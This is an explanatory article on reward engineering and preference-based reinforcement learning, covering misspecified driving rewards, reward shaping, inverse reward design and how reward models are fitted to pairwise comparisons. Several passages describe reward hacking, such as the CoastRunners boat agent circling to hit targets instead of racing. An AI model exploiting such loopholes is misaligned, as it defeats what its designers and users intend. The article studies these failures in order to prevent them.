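# Learning reward functions from human preferences, and the difficulty of understanding what was learned

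## What is the reward engineering problem?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The reward is a number the agent receives after each step, and a person has to decide what earns it. This is easy in chess or Go, because the rules determine who has won. Most of what people want from a machine has no built-in score, and a rule that looks right may leave out something everyone took for granted. Reward engineering is the work of setting up rewards so that an agent that maximises them behaves as intended. The reward engineering problem is that this work is hard, and that a capable agent will act on any mistakes its designers made.

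Preference-based reinforcement learning is one response to this problem. People look at pairs of behaviours and pick the better one, and a program fits a reward function to their choices. This fitted function, called a reward model, replaces the hand-written reward in training. It is usually a neural network with too many parameters for anyone to read, so the people who made the choices have trouble finding out what it rewards.

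### Agent, policy, reward and return

*Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) describes a small simulated world, a six-by-six grid with some barriers, food in one corner and water in another. An agent lives there for 75,000 time steps. At each step, the agent's state consists of its position, whether it is hungry and whether it is thirsty. It then takes an action, which can be moving north, south, east or west, eating, or drinking. Eating removes hunger for one step. Drinking removes thirst, which then has a one-in-ten chance of returning at each later step. A thirsty agent cannot eat, so it cannot just stay beside the food.

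A policy π is the rule the agent uses to choose its actions, for instance "go to the water when thirsty, otherwise go to the food". The probability that the agent takes action a in state s is π(a|s). A trajectory τ = ((s₀, a₀), (s₁, a₁), …) is the sequence of states and actions in one stretch of the agent's behaviour, and a segment is a short piece of a trajectory.

A reward function R assigns a number to each step. One reward function for this world gives −0.05 for a step on which the agent is hungry and thirsty, −0.01 when it is hungry but not thirsty, 0.5 when it is neither, and 1.0 when it is thirsty but not hungry. Suppose the agent stands at the water, hungry and thirsty. It drinks, walks five squares to the food without getting thirsty again, and eats. The reward is −0.05 on the first step, −0.01 on each of the next six, and 0.5 on the last. The sum, 0.39, is the return of the trajectory.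 Many algorithms give later rewards less weight by multiplying the reward at step t by γᵗ, where γ is slightly below one. With γ = 0.99, the value Singh and colleagues used, the return falls to about 0.36.

The same policy can produce many trajectories, since moves sometimes fail and thirst returns at random. Training therefore aims at the highest return on average:

$$\pi^{*}=\arg\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^{t}R(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

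Here T is the number of steps, 𝔼 is the average over the trajectories that the policy π produces, and γ = 1 gives the plain sum of the rewards. Singh and colleagues point out that the theory and algorithms work the same way for any bounded rewards, wherever they come from. This makes the method very general, but it takes R as given and doesn't specify how to find a good one.

### The true objective and its stand-in

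Singh and colleagues cared about one thing only in the grid world: the number of steps on which the agent was not hungry. They called this score fitness, by analogy with evolution, and kept it apart from the reward that drives learning. Bewley and Lecue (2022), in *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions*, carried the distinction over to agents that people train. In their notation F is the true quality of a whole trajectory, and R is "a mere proxy" which turns that overall standard into pressure on each single decision. F corresponds to the true objective, meaning what the people concerned want from the agent, and the goal they really have is

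$$\arg\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\left[F(\tau)\right]$$

In the grid world, agents did very poorly when they were rewarded for exactly what counts, with a positive reward for steps without hunger and zero for everything else. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions, each of which assigned a value between −1 and 1 to each of the four combinations of hunger and thirst, and measured the average fitness that agents reached under each function. They suggest that the poor result is probably due to how the agent explores. It starts with estimates near zero for every action, so when rewards can be negative, untried actions come to look better than the ones it has already tried, and it tries them next. Without negative rewards, the agent lacks this incentive to explore.

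Rewards that could also penalise hunger did better. Every reward function that beat the best purely hunger-based one penalised thirst as well, although thirst does not directly affect fitness. Fitness peaked when thirst lowered a hungry agent's reward by 0.04 per step, and some reward functions favoured avoiding thirst so strongly that the agent did not eat often enough.

Reward and fitness diverged further in their second experiment. The world held two boxes, and the agent could eat only by opening a closed box and eating on the next step. In one version the boxes stayed empty for the first 10,000 of 20,000 steps, so nothing the agent did in that half could raise its fitness. The best of 54,000 reward functions still penalized a hungry agent slightly less when a box was half-open (−0.01) than it usually did (−0.05). Agents trained on it practised opening boxes while there was nothing to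 eat, and fed at a nearly constant rate once food appeared. Agents trained on the best reward based on hunger alone had to start learning about boxes only then.

So a good reward function need not look like the objective it serves. The four numbers in the worked example above are the best reward function from the first experiment, and when the agent is not hungry, they give it twice as much reward for being thirsty as for not being thirsty. Steps without hunger are so rare in this world that Singh and colleagues left them out when they computed the thirst penalty, but someone who saw only the numbers might conclude that the designer wanted a thirsty agent. To judge the function, a reader has to know the numbers, which situations the agent will meet, and how it learns.

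The agent adapts to a fixed reward function, while in an outer process someone or something adapts the reward function so that it serves the objective, F, better. Singh and colleagues could run the outer process as an exhaustive search because their F was a formula. *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* considers a human designer, whose own goals must become goals for the agent, and for such a person F is usually not written down. Even a clear measure of success may be useless for training. Allievi, Stone and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, note that a faithful reward is often sparse, say 1 for success and 0 for everything else, and that experts tend to replace it with a denser one found by ad hoc trial and error.

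A designer may write a reward that differs from the true objective on purpose, to help the agent learn. The reward may also differ because the designer forgot something or settled for what OpenAI, in *faulty reward functions*, called "imperfect but easily measured proxies". The reason cannot be determined from the text of the reward alone. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposed treating a written reward as evidence about what its designer wants, interpreted in light of the training situations the designer had in mind. In other situations, the same reward may lead to behaviour that nobody intended.

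Some authors use "reward engineering" more narrowly, to mean searching for the right weights when a reward is the sum of several terms. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a thesis, shows how fast this search grows. An agent had a main task and up to three requirements on its behaviour, each added to the reward with its own weight. Trying seven values per weight means 7 combinations for one requirement, 49 for two and 343 for three. Expert knowledge can reduce the number, but the thesis concludes that the approach does not scale as tasks become more complex.

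The existence of a suitable reward is not really in dispute. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger et al., 2018) gives a short argument for it. If the set of histories in which the agent behaves as its user wants is not empty, then a reward can be given every few steps as long as the history so far belongs to that set. An agent that maximises this reward perfectly will behave as the user wants. But to write the reward down, the designer would need a complete description of good behaviour, which is what the designer lacked in the first place.

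### Dewey's principle and Christiano's question

Daniel Dewey named the problem in "Reinforcement Learning and the Reward Engineering Principle", a 2014 paper for *Implementing Selves with Safe Motivational Systems and Self-Improvement*, a symposium of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). Dewey's principle is that as reinforcement learning systems become more powerful, designing their rewards becomes "both more important and more difficult" (quoted by Bewley and Lecue).

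Reward engineering becomes more important as an agent can affect more. Leike and colleagues contrast a single robot arm with an agent that acts on the internet through a browser, and choosing music for someone with cleaning their room, where there is more to break. Reward engineering also becomes more difficult, because a complex task depends on more details of what the user wants and a stronger agent finds mistakes in the reward that a weaker one would never have found. Leike and colleagues note that a more competent agent may also be better at avoiding unsafe states. That helps when the reward already penalizes those states, but not in the cases Dewey's principle concerns, where the reward function omits them or assigns them positive reward.

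Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, restated the principle as a question in 2016. In his setup, an evaluator looks at a record of an agent's behaviour and returns a reward between 0 and 1, and training pushes the agent towards high rewards. Christiano assumes that the evaluator is "smarter" than the agent, makes good decisions, and is available as often as anyone likes. He asks how the evaluation should work so that making good decisions is also the agent's best strategy for earning reward. The assumptions are deliberately generous. They rule out problems caused by limited access to the evaluator or by its incompetence, in order to see what difficulty is left.

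Christiano knew of three basic approaches:

- In direct supervision, the evaluator judges the agent's behaviour and the agent learns to maximise those judgements.
- In imitation learning, the evaluator performs the task and the agent learns to produce behaviour that looks the same.
- In inverse reinforcement learning, a program observes the evaluator's behaviour, infers a reward function which that behaviour roughly maximises, and uses it to evaluate the agent.

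Preference learning counts as direct supervision because Christiano allows the evaluator to compare two behaviours instead of grading one by itself. Like inverse reinforcement learning, it infers a reward function, but it does so from a person's judgements of behaviour, and that person need not be able to perform the task. Bewley and Lecue note that comparisons take little expertise and don't require the person to fix an absolute scale, which makes the answers less variable than direct scores. Christiano also raised a further difficulty, that the evaluator may be unable to see everything that matters about the behaviour.

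An agent may need weeks of playing time to learn a single Atari game, as Leike and colleagues observe, and no one can judge every step of that. *Reward engineering*, a separate text by Christiano, uses the term more loosely, for replacing a hard-to-optimise objective with a learned proxy. It suggests a simple remedy, which is to train a program to predict human judgements and use the predictions in place of the real ones. A reward model fitted to preferences does this. It makes the method practical, but the agent is then trained on a program's estimate of what a person would have said.

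### Two ways to understand a reward function

According to Bewley and Lecue, how well the finished agent serves its users depends on how much reward its policy earns under R and how well R agrees with F. Developers can measure the first by running the agent, but they have nothing to measure the second against, because F exists only as somebody's wishes. They can check R against further choices by the same people, but beyond that they have to assess how R is built and what it will lead an agent to do. Bewley and Lecue call this largely a problem of interpretability, meaning whether a person can understand how a model gets from its inputs to its outputs.

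People can gain such understanding in two ways. A model is interpretable by construction (Bewley and Lecue write "intrinsically interpretable") when its designers restrict it from the start to a form that people can read, such as a short list of rules. The four numbers for hunger and thirst are an example, because they specify the whole function. A post hoc explanation is an account of an opaque model produced after training, such as an estimate of which inputs influence the reward most. Designers can then use whatever model fits best, but because the explanation is separate from the model, it may be incomplete or wrong. In 2022, Bewley and Lecue knew of some post hoc work on learned rewards but of no earlier attempt to make such rewards interpretable by construction.

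Training with a reward model separates what the agent should achieve from how it achieves it, so Leike and colleagues think that anyone who understands the reward function knows what the agent is optimising for. The essay *Reward is not the optimization target* disputes that inference. It argues that reward shapes the agent's network during training, and that the resulting agent need not value reward at all. If this is right, people can still learn from a readable reward function which behaviour training reinforced, but they have to examine the trained policy as well.

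The case for learning rewards assumes, as Leike and colleagues state, that a model can learn what users intend accurately enough and that, for many tasks, judging a result is easier than producing it. Where both assumptions hold, a learned reward can capture wishes that no one managed to write as a formula. A hand-written reward often misses such wishes, but its author can reread it, find the faulty term and change it. People can't correct a learned reward this way, because a neural network fitted to several thousand choices has no such term.

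## Why do hand-written reward functions go wrong?

A designer can correct a faulty term in a hand-written reward only after noticing the fault, which is hard because every term may look sensible while the behaviour that maximises their sum is bad. Designers leave out things that matter or give them the wrong weights. They reward a particular method when they meant to reward a result, and they overlook situations that the agent later meets. For some tasks, no reward of the usual kind works. Many of the best-documented examples of faulty rewards come from self-driving cars, because *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) examined published driving rewards and calculated which behaviour each one favours.

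### Missing terms and wrong weights

If a driving agent's reward has a term for progress but none for passengers' comfort, the agent is not penalised for accelerating and braking hard. Knox and colleagues list what a complete driving reward might have to cover: progress, travel time, collisions, the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passengers' experience, and effects on everyone outside the car. Several of these are hard to turn into numbers. The obvious measure of progress is the share of the route completed, but by that measure a taxi that always stops halfway does as well as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before they start, though most passengers would much prefer the second. Terms can also overlap, so a designer who penalises both collisions and repair costs penalises the agent twice for the same damage.

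Even when a reward function has the right terms, their weights can be badly wrong. Suppose a designer gives a car one point for every 10 metres and subtracts 100 points for a crash. A completed 5 km trip earns 500 points. A car that crashes halfway earns 250 points, loses 100, and finishes with 150. A car that stays parked gets 0, so this reward favours driving over staying parked even when a crash halfway is certain.

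Raising the penalty to 1,000 puts the crash at −750, well below the parked car. But the agent's real choice is whether to drive at some risk of crashing. If the risk on each trip is q, driving earns on average

$$(1-q)\cdot 500+q\cdot(-750)=500-1250\,q$$

which is above zero for any q below 0.4. An agent that crashes on every third trip should therefore still drive.

Knox and colleagues turned this kind of calculation into a general check. They take a safe default such as staying parked (τ_idle), a risky venture that succeeds (τ_succ) and the same venture when it fails (τ_crash). Then they look for the probability of success p at which the reward function is indifferent between the default and the gamble, where G stands for the return:

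$$G(\tau_{\text{idle}})=p\,G(\tau_{\text{succ}})+(1-p)\,G(\tau_{\text{crash}})$$

They call p the indifference point and compare it with the risk that people accept. To make p easier to judge, they convert it into kilometres driven per crash. In the example, p is 0.6, which means 1.5 completed trips for every trip that ends in a crash halfway, or 10 km of driving per crash. With these point values, the break-even distance in kilometres is always the crash penalty divided by 100, so a designer who wanted at least 100,000 km between crashes would need a penalty of ten million points. Few people would arrive at that figure by choosing a number that feels severe.

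The review covered 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving, mostly from leading robotics and machine learning venues. The reviewers studied ten in detail and had to write to request missing information about nine, since only one paper fully described its reward and the related settings. Nine of the ten rewards were specified clearly enough to test. Seven gave a higher return for crashing halfway through a trip than for staying parked. The other two ranked these outcomes correctly but still favored driving at very high crash rates. Even under the strictest of the nine, an agent that crashed 2,000 times as often as a drunk American aged 16 or 17 would get a higher return from driving than from staying parked.

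The teenager's crash rate is a rough estimate, the rate for the age group multiplied by 37 to account for alcohol, but the gap is so large that the imprecision hardly matters. One of the nine rewards was written for a racing video game, where real-world standards don't apply. The calculations also leave out discounting, although nearly all the papers used it in training.

One practical argument for low crash penalties is that an untrained agent crashes constantly, so a realistic penalty may teach it to stand still before it has learned to drive. Knox and colleagues reply that this is a problem with learning and should not change the definition of the task. Designers can start from a policy that already drives acceptably, or raise the penalty to its true value as the agent improves. Agents can also learn to stand still when the crash penalty is low. *CaRL* (2025) describes agents that got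 stuck standing still on many routes because they were already collecting good rewards for their position and orientation.

### Rewarding the method instead of the result

The best-known example of a loophole comes from CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Most people think the aim is to finish the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and none for progress around the course. *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (Clark and Amodei, OpenAI, 2016) describes how researchers trained an agent on the score, assuming it would reflect how well a player raced.

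The agent found a lagoon where it could keep turning in a large circle and knocking over three targets, timing its turns to hit them just as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20% more than human players. Researchers call it reward hacking when an agent gets high reward in ways the designer did not want. Knox and colleagues consider the term unfair to the agent, which correctly optimised a flawed reward, so they speak of loopholes instead.

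DeepMind (2020) describes the points as a shaping reward, an extra reward that guides an agent towards a goal it would otherwise take long to find. OpenAI's researchers used the game's own score and had not added the points for that purpose, but the points still worked like a hint, because a boat that races normally hits targets on its way. The score therefore rose with good racing until an agent found a way to score highly without racing well.

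Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm ran into a similar problem in 1998, when they trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away, and it rode in circles around the starting point. Klassen (2016), in seminar slides on reward shaping, gives a simpler example, a row of positions leading to a goal. Each step costs 1 point and reaching the goal earns 100. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 points for every step in the right direction. A step forward now earns a net 2 points and a step back still costs 1, so an agent that goes back and forth gains a point on every round trip and, given enough time, scores more than one that goes to the goal.

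The remedy in this case is to subtract 3 points for each step back. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell found the general rule in 1999, in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which may for instance be higher the closer the state is to the goal. When the agent moves from s to s′, it receives its ordinary reward plus

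$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

The theorem is that whatever the potential, the best policies under R + F are exactly the best policies under R. To see why, add up the extra rewards over a trajectory of T steps, with the usual discounting:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^{t}F(s_t,s_{t+1})=\gamma^{T}\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

The potential of each intermediate state is added once and subtracted once, so only the terms for the first and last states remain. The agent cannot choose its first state. The last state's term disappears if final states have potential zero, or if the task goes on indefinitely and discounting shrinks the term to zero. Every policy's return then changes by the same amount, −Φ(s₀), so the ranking of policies stays the same. Klassen notes that nearly optimal policies also stay nearly optimal.

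With any other kind of bonus, the total can depend on the route. A loop may bring a net gain, as it did for the bicycle, or one route between two states may earn more than another. If the extra bonus outweighs the difference in true reward, the best policy changes. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that their condition is necessary when the designer knows nothing more about the task. Any other added reward may then make a worse policy score highest. Such a bonus may be harmless in a particular task, but the designer has to show that separately.

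A shaping reward of the safe kind affects only how the agent learns. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2011) analyzes Q-learning, a standard method in which the agent keeps an estimate of the future reward for each action in each state. An agent that receives the shaping reward makes the same updates as one that receives no shaping reward but starts with its estimates raised by the potential Φ. A poorly chosen potential can therefore slow learning, and even a well-chosen one cannot correct a true reward R that is wrong.

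Few of the driving papers took this precaution. Knox and colleagues found hints about method in 13 of the 19, such as rewards for staying near the centre of the lane, overtaking, steering straight or not changing lanes. A penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving erratically. They studied eight of the 13 in detail, and none of the eight separated its hints from its true reward or guaranteed that the best policy would still be best with the hints added. Only one discussed the harm, reporting that its racing car missed the best line partly because the reward kept it in the middle of the track.

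More recent work suggests the habit persists. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists similar hints as common and warns that combining them with safety rewards may produce a car that keeps following slow traffic. *CaRL* finds that many current systems still add up several hand-made terms for the desired speed, position and orientation, and proposes a simpler reward with far fewer hints.

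### Situations the designer did not foresee

A reward function can work in every situation the designer tried and fail in a new one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary engineer, Alice, who builds a robot that should reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. Alice tests it on maps with grass and dirt paths, but in use the robot comes to lava, which she never considered. The reward it assigns to lava is therefore arbitrary, and a robot that takes that reward literally may drive into it.

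Inverse reward design, their method for inferring what Alice wants, assumes that the weights she wrote down, w̃, tend to produce behaviour in the training environment M̃ that is good by the weights she really wants, w*:

$$P(\tilde w\mid w^{*},\tilde M)\;\propto\;\exp\!\Big(\beta\;\mathbb{E}\big[\,w^{*\top}\phi(\tau)\,\big]\Big)$$

Here φ(τ) lists the features of a trajectory, such as how many steps it spends on grass, and w*ᵀφ(τ) is its true return. The average is over the trajectories that the robot produces in M̃ when it follows Alice's written weights, and β sets how good a designer we assume she is. A program can then use Bayes' rule to infer the probable true weights from the written ones. The training maps contain no lava, so a heavy penalty for lava and a small bonus for it would have produced the same behaviour there, and both remain possible. The robot plans for the worst of the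 plausible rewards and drives around the lava.

In simulations on maps with 5% lava, the researchers counted how often the robot's path crossed the lava. Inverse reward design reliably kept the robot out when the reward used direct indicators of the terrain. It also helped in a model of reward hacking, where two sensors agreed throughout training but disagreed about the new terrain. A robot that took the reward literally went to cells that only one sensor identified as the target, while a robot using inverse reward design chose a target that both sensors identified. All methods did much worse when the robot first sorted noisy observations with a classifier trained only on grass, dirt and targets, because the classifier could easily mistake some lava for the target.

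A robot this cautious avoids good surprises as well as bad ones. The method also needs a list of possible rewards that includes something close to the true one, and it must repeatedly solve a planning problem, which is slow in complex environments. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected the robot to do better if it used its uncertainty to decide when to ask the designer.

### Tasks that no reward on single steps can express

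Most reinforcement learning uses rewards that depend only on the current step, called Markov rewards. The argument by Leike and colleagues that a suitable reward always exists does not cover Markov rewards, because it lets the reward depend on the agent's whole history. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that no Markov reward can express some tasks, whether the task is specified as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies or a ranking of trajectories.

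One of their examples has two states with two actions in each. The agent should choose a different action in each state, and it doesn't matter which action goes with which state. Suppose, for simplicity, that the agent alternates between the states, A and B, whatever it does. Let a₁ and a₂ be the total reward it collects in A by always choosing action 1 or action 2 there, and b₁ and b₂ the same for B. The acceptable policies have returns a₁ + b₂ and a₂ + b₁, and the unacceptable ones have returns a₁ + b₁ and a₂ + b₂. Both pairs add up to a₁ + a₂ + b₁ + b₂, so the two acceptable policies cannot both have higher returns than the two unacceptable ones, whatever rewards the designer picks.

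A more natural example is "always move in the same direction" on a grid. Any of the four directions is acceptable, but a reward that depends only on the agent's position and current move cannot take account of the previous move. The designer can fix this by adding the previous move to the state. *Reward machines* are a more systematic remedy. They use a small set of internal states to record what has happened so far, and the reward can depend on that record. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows that reward machines can express the two-state task. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) shows that rewards with several components can also express it, and proves that they can pick out any set of deterministic policies apart from degenerate cases.

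Abel and colleagues also drew random sets of acceptable policies for small environments, mostly with four states and three actions, and tested whether a Markov reward existed for each set. In nearly every setting, some sets had none, and this became more common as the acceptable policies grew less alike. Random sets are not the tasks people usually care about, so the experiment doesn't show how often designers will meet the limit in practice. Some of the counterexamples are also contestable. One requires a reward that separates two policies that differ only in a state neither ever reaches. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) treats preferences between policies as preferences between the outcomes they produce, and on that view a reward doesn't need to separate these two.

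Another of their theorems, more relevant to everyday design, shows that for some tasks a suitable reward exists in each of several environments, but no single reward works in all of them. A designer who doesn't know exactly where the agent will be used may then be unable to write one correct reward, however carefully they think about the task.

### Design by trial and error

In practice, designers write a reward, train an agent, watch what it does and adjust the numbers. All eight driving teams that described their process to Knox and colleagues had worked this way, as had 92% of the 24 practitioners whom Booth and colleagues surveyed for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*. The procedure probably catches crude loopholes, and Knox and colleagues suspect this is why they found no driving agent that strayed as far from its designers' intent as the boat did. But trial and error also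 fits the reward to one learning algorithm, one group of settings and the situations that came up during testing.

A reward function that works well with one learning setting can fail with another. Booth and colleagues showed this in the grid world of Singh and colleagues, where the true objective is to avoid hunger. They trained Q-learning agents on 5,196 reward functions, each made up of four numbers, and ranked the functions by how well the agents did on the true objective. When they changed the discount factor γ from 0.99 to 0.8, the new ranking was almost unrelated to the old one, with a correlation of 0.07 on a scale from −1 to 1.

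They then asked 30 people from four American research universities to solve the task in a one-hour session. More than half were doctoral students, and all had used or studied reinforcement learning. Each participant chose the four numbers, an algorithm and its settings, then trained at least three agents and submitted the best combination. All the available algorithms could learn from the true objective alone, which gave a reward of 1 for each step without hunger and 0 otherwise, but 97% of the participants still added hints.

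Many participants chose a reward that worked better with their own set-up than with others. The researchers looked at the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and whose final choice was correct at least in the easy layouts, with food and water in neighbouring corners. They retrained agents on every reward these participants had tried, using three standard algorithms with fixed settings. For 15 of the 22 (68%), a rejected reward did much better than the submitted one with at least one algorithm. One participant had dropped a reward that scored about 138,000 for one that scored about 1,000 with the same algorithm. This test is fairly easy to fail, because one much better result is enough and participants had been asked only to find a combination that worked. The result is evidence that how well a reward works depends on the algorithm, but it is weaker evidence about how good the submitted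 combinations were.

The study also found that 53% of the participants submitted a reward that failed to encode the task. A weak learning algorithm cannot explain this, because the researchers computed a near-optimal policy for each reward directly and checked whether it kept the agent fed as well as the best policy for the true objective. In the easy layouts, 25 of the 30 rewards passed, but only 14 still passed when food and water were in opposite corners. The participants knew that the layout would vary, but many of their rewards were right only for some layouts, which is the kind of error that inverse reward design assumes.

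The researchers traced most of these failures to a misunderstanding about what a reward is. In their recorded comments, 83% of the participants judged how good each state was by itself and gave better states higher numbers, although the agent maximises the sum of rewards over time. One participant rated being neither hungry nor thirsty as best (1.0), being both as worst (−1.0), and being only hungry (0.3) as better than being only thirsty (−0.35). This is a plausible ranking of single moments, but an agent beside the water can collect 0.3 on most steps by drinking, while each trip to the food risks a long walk back at −1.0 per step. The best policy under these numbers is therefore to keep drinking and never eat.

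About 30% of the participants mentioned that rewards add up over time. One of them warned that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty would keep the agent at the water, but submitted a reward function that gave 0.5 for exactly that state and failed when the food was far away. The study covers a single, very simple task, chosen because its true objective can be stated in one line. In tasks such as driving, where the objective is unclear, designers have no such statement to check their reward functions against.

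Language models can now write and revise reward code, as in *RDA* (2026), but *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) describes how this code also goes wrong. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) keeps the reward as a weighted sum, but derives its terms from outcomes people say they want and leaves out redundant terms. It sets the weights by asking people which behaviours they prefer.

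## How is a reward function learned from pairwise comparisons?

Preference-based reinforcement learning can fit the entire reward function to people's choices, without any hand-chosen terms. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) developed the version that researchers later applied to language models. They wanted a method for tasks where people can recognise good behaviour but cannot demonstrate it, such as moving a robot whose body is nothing like a human's. The method also had to be usable by non-experts and take little of their time.

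### The training loop

The method repeats six steps:

1. The agent acts under its current policy, which produces trajectories.
2. A program cuts short segments out of these trajectories and selects pairs of them.
3. A person watches the two segments of a pair as video clips, one to two seconds long, and picks the better one. The person can also declare a tie or answer "can't tell", in which case the program leaves the pair out.
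4. The program adjusts the reward model, a neural network, so that it predicts the answers collected so far.
5. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy to maximise the sum of the rewards that the model assigns.
6. The changed policy reaches new situations, and the program draws new pairs from them.

In practice these steps happen at the same time, so the reward changes while the agent is learning from it. Christiano and colleagues therefore chose learning algorithms that cope well with a changing reward. They collected some comparisons of a randomly acting policy's behavior before training began, then asked for fewer and fewer as training went on.

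The reward model makes the loop practical. People judged less than 1% of what the agents did, and the model supplied the rewards for the rest.

People needed some time to understand even a very short clip, and beyond a certain length their viewing time grew in proportion to the clip's length. The reward model learned more per answer from longer clips but less per frame, so the researchers looked for the shortest length at which viewing time was still proportional. Since the two clips in a comparison usually start from different situations, one agent may look better only because it started in a better position. For the Atari games, the researchers told people to ignore how the agent got into its starting situation and to judge only what happened in the clip.

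### Why people compare instead of scoring

A comparison needs no absolute scale, so it doesn't matter if one person's 7 is another person's 5. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that a score usually depends on an unstated baseline, whereas in a comparison the other segment is the baseline and researchers can control it. Christiano and colleagues found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues found the same in early trials with text, described in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). Both groups were reporting what they saw in practice, and *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) calls the greater ease of comparisons an assumption.

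Direct tests of comparisons against scores have had mixed results. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026), 15 experts judged 150 Chinese paintings both by comparing them in pairs and by scoring them, with five experts for each of three kinds of painting. On a measure of agreement from 0 to 1, the experts' rankings reached 0.795 when they came from comparisons and 0.697 when they came from scores. The experts made 45,900 comparisons and gave only 3,750 scores, but comparisons still produced higher agreement when the researchers equalised the number of judgements.

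For translation, by contrast, comparisons were no more reliable than scores. Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018), in *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, asked 16 students to score 800 translations on a five-point scale and 14 students to compare the same translations in pairs. Agreement between raters was 0.23 for scores and 0.24 for comparisons, where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Correcting for differences in how raters used the scale raised agreement on scores to 0.28. A reward model fitted to the corrected scores also ranked translations better than one fitted to the comparisons. The students found comparing slightly easier, but had trouble with pairs that were similar or similarly bad.

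Seeing two responses together may also change which qualities people consider. In *Peering Through Preferences* (2023), annotators judged responses from language models one at a time and, separately, in pairs. The two sets of judgements disagreed about which response was better in 58% of 500 cases, perhaps because the annotators considered different qualities in the two settings. If so, a comparison is not just a less noisy way to get the same information as individual scores.

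Comparisons can also be easier for the learning program to learn from. Christiano and colleagues tested this with a simulated labeller, a program that answers from a known reward function in place of a person. In one version it compared segments, and in the other it gave each segment's exact total reward. The robotics agents learned much better from the comparisons, although the exact totals contain more information. The researchers think this is because the totals varied so widely that they were hard to predict. In the Atari games, where the researchers limited each reward to a small range, neither version was consistently better.

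Other kinds of feedback may make better use of a person's time than pairwise comparisons. Users in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) found pairwise comparisons easier than answering on a scale, but the scale produced significantly better results overall. In *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), ten expert users spent 21 minutes with each of two tools, one for comparing groups of behaviours and one for comparing pairs. Policies trained on the group comparisons earned an average reward of 1,043, against 648 for pairs, and did better in seven of the ten sessions.

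### From choices to rewards

To turn choices into rewards, a program needs a choice model, an assumption about how a person's hidden reward function leads to the choices they make. Christiano and colleagues used the Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952; rival models can give different rewards for the same answers. Let Ĝ(σ) be the return of segment σ under the current reward model. The probability that a person prefers segment σ¹ to segment σ² is then

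$$P(\sigma^1\succ\sigma^2)=\frac{e^{\hat G(\sigma^1)}}{e^{\hat G(\sigma^1)}+e^{\hat G(\sigma^2)}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\hat G(\sigma^1)-\hat G(\sigma^2))}}$$

The predicted probability that a person prefers one segment to another depends only on the difference between their returns. If the reward model gives one segment a return of 3 and the other a return of 1, the predicted probability that a person picks the first is 1/(1 + e⁻²), or about 0.88. Similarly, the gap between two chess players' Elo ratings predicts how often one will beat the other.

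The program then compares its predictions with the answers, using the cross-entropy loss:

$$\text{loss}(\hat r)=-\sum_{(\sigma^1,\sigma^2,\mu)}\Big[\mu_1\ln P(\sigma^1\succ\sigma^2)+\mu_2\ln P(\sigma^2\succ\sigma^1)\Big]$$

The sum runs over all recorded comparisons. If the person picked the first segment, μ₁ is 1 and μ₂ is 0. If they picked the second, μ₁ is 0 and μ₂ is 1. For a tie, both are 0.5. In the example, the loss is −ln 0.88 ≈ 0.13 if the person picks the segment with a return of 3, and −ln 0.12 ≈ 2.13 if they pick the other one.

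Training adjusts the reward model to lower the loss, which raises the predicted return of the segment the person chose and lowers that of the one they rejected. The size of the change is proportional to the probability the model had given to the rejected segment. If the predicted returns are 3 and 1, the model gives the first segment a 0.88 probability of being chosen and the second 0.12. If one update moves each return by half the rejected segment's probability, choosing the first segment changes the returns to 3.06 and 0.94, and the first segment's probability rises slightly to 0.89. Choosing the second changes them to 2.56 and 1.44, and the first segment's probability falls to 0.75.

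If 100 people judge this pair and 88 pick the first segment, the pushes cancel out, because 88 × 0.12 equals 12 × 0.88. The returns then stay two points apart. So the size of the gap depends on how often people disagree. If everyone picked the first segment, nothing in the loss would stop the gap from growing.

Christiano and colleagues limited this growth with a penalty on large network parameters. They also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, since people sometimes click the wrong option even when the choice is obvious. This assumption changes the prediction from 0.88 to 0.9 × 0.88 + 0.05 = 0.84. Every answer now gets a probability of at least 0.05, so a single mistake can add at most 3.0 to the loss.

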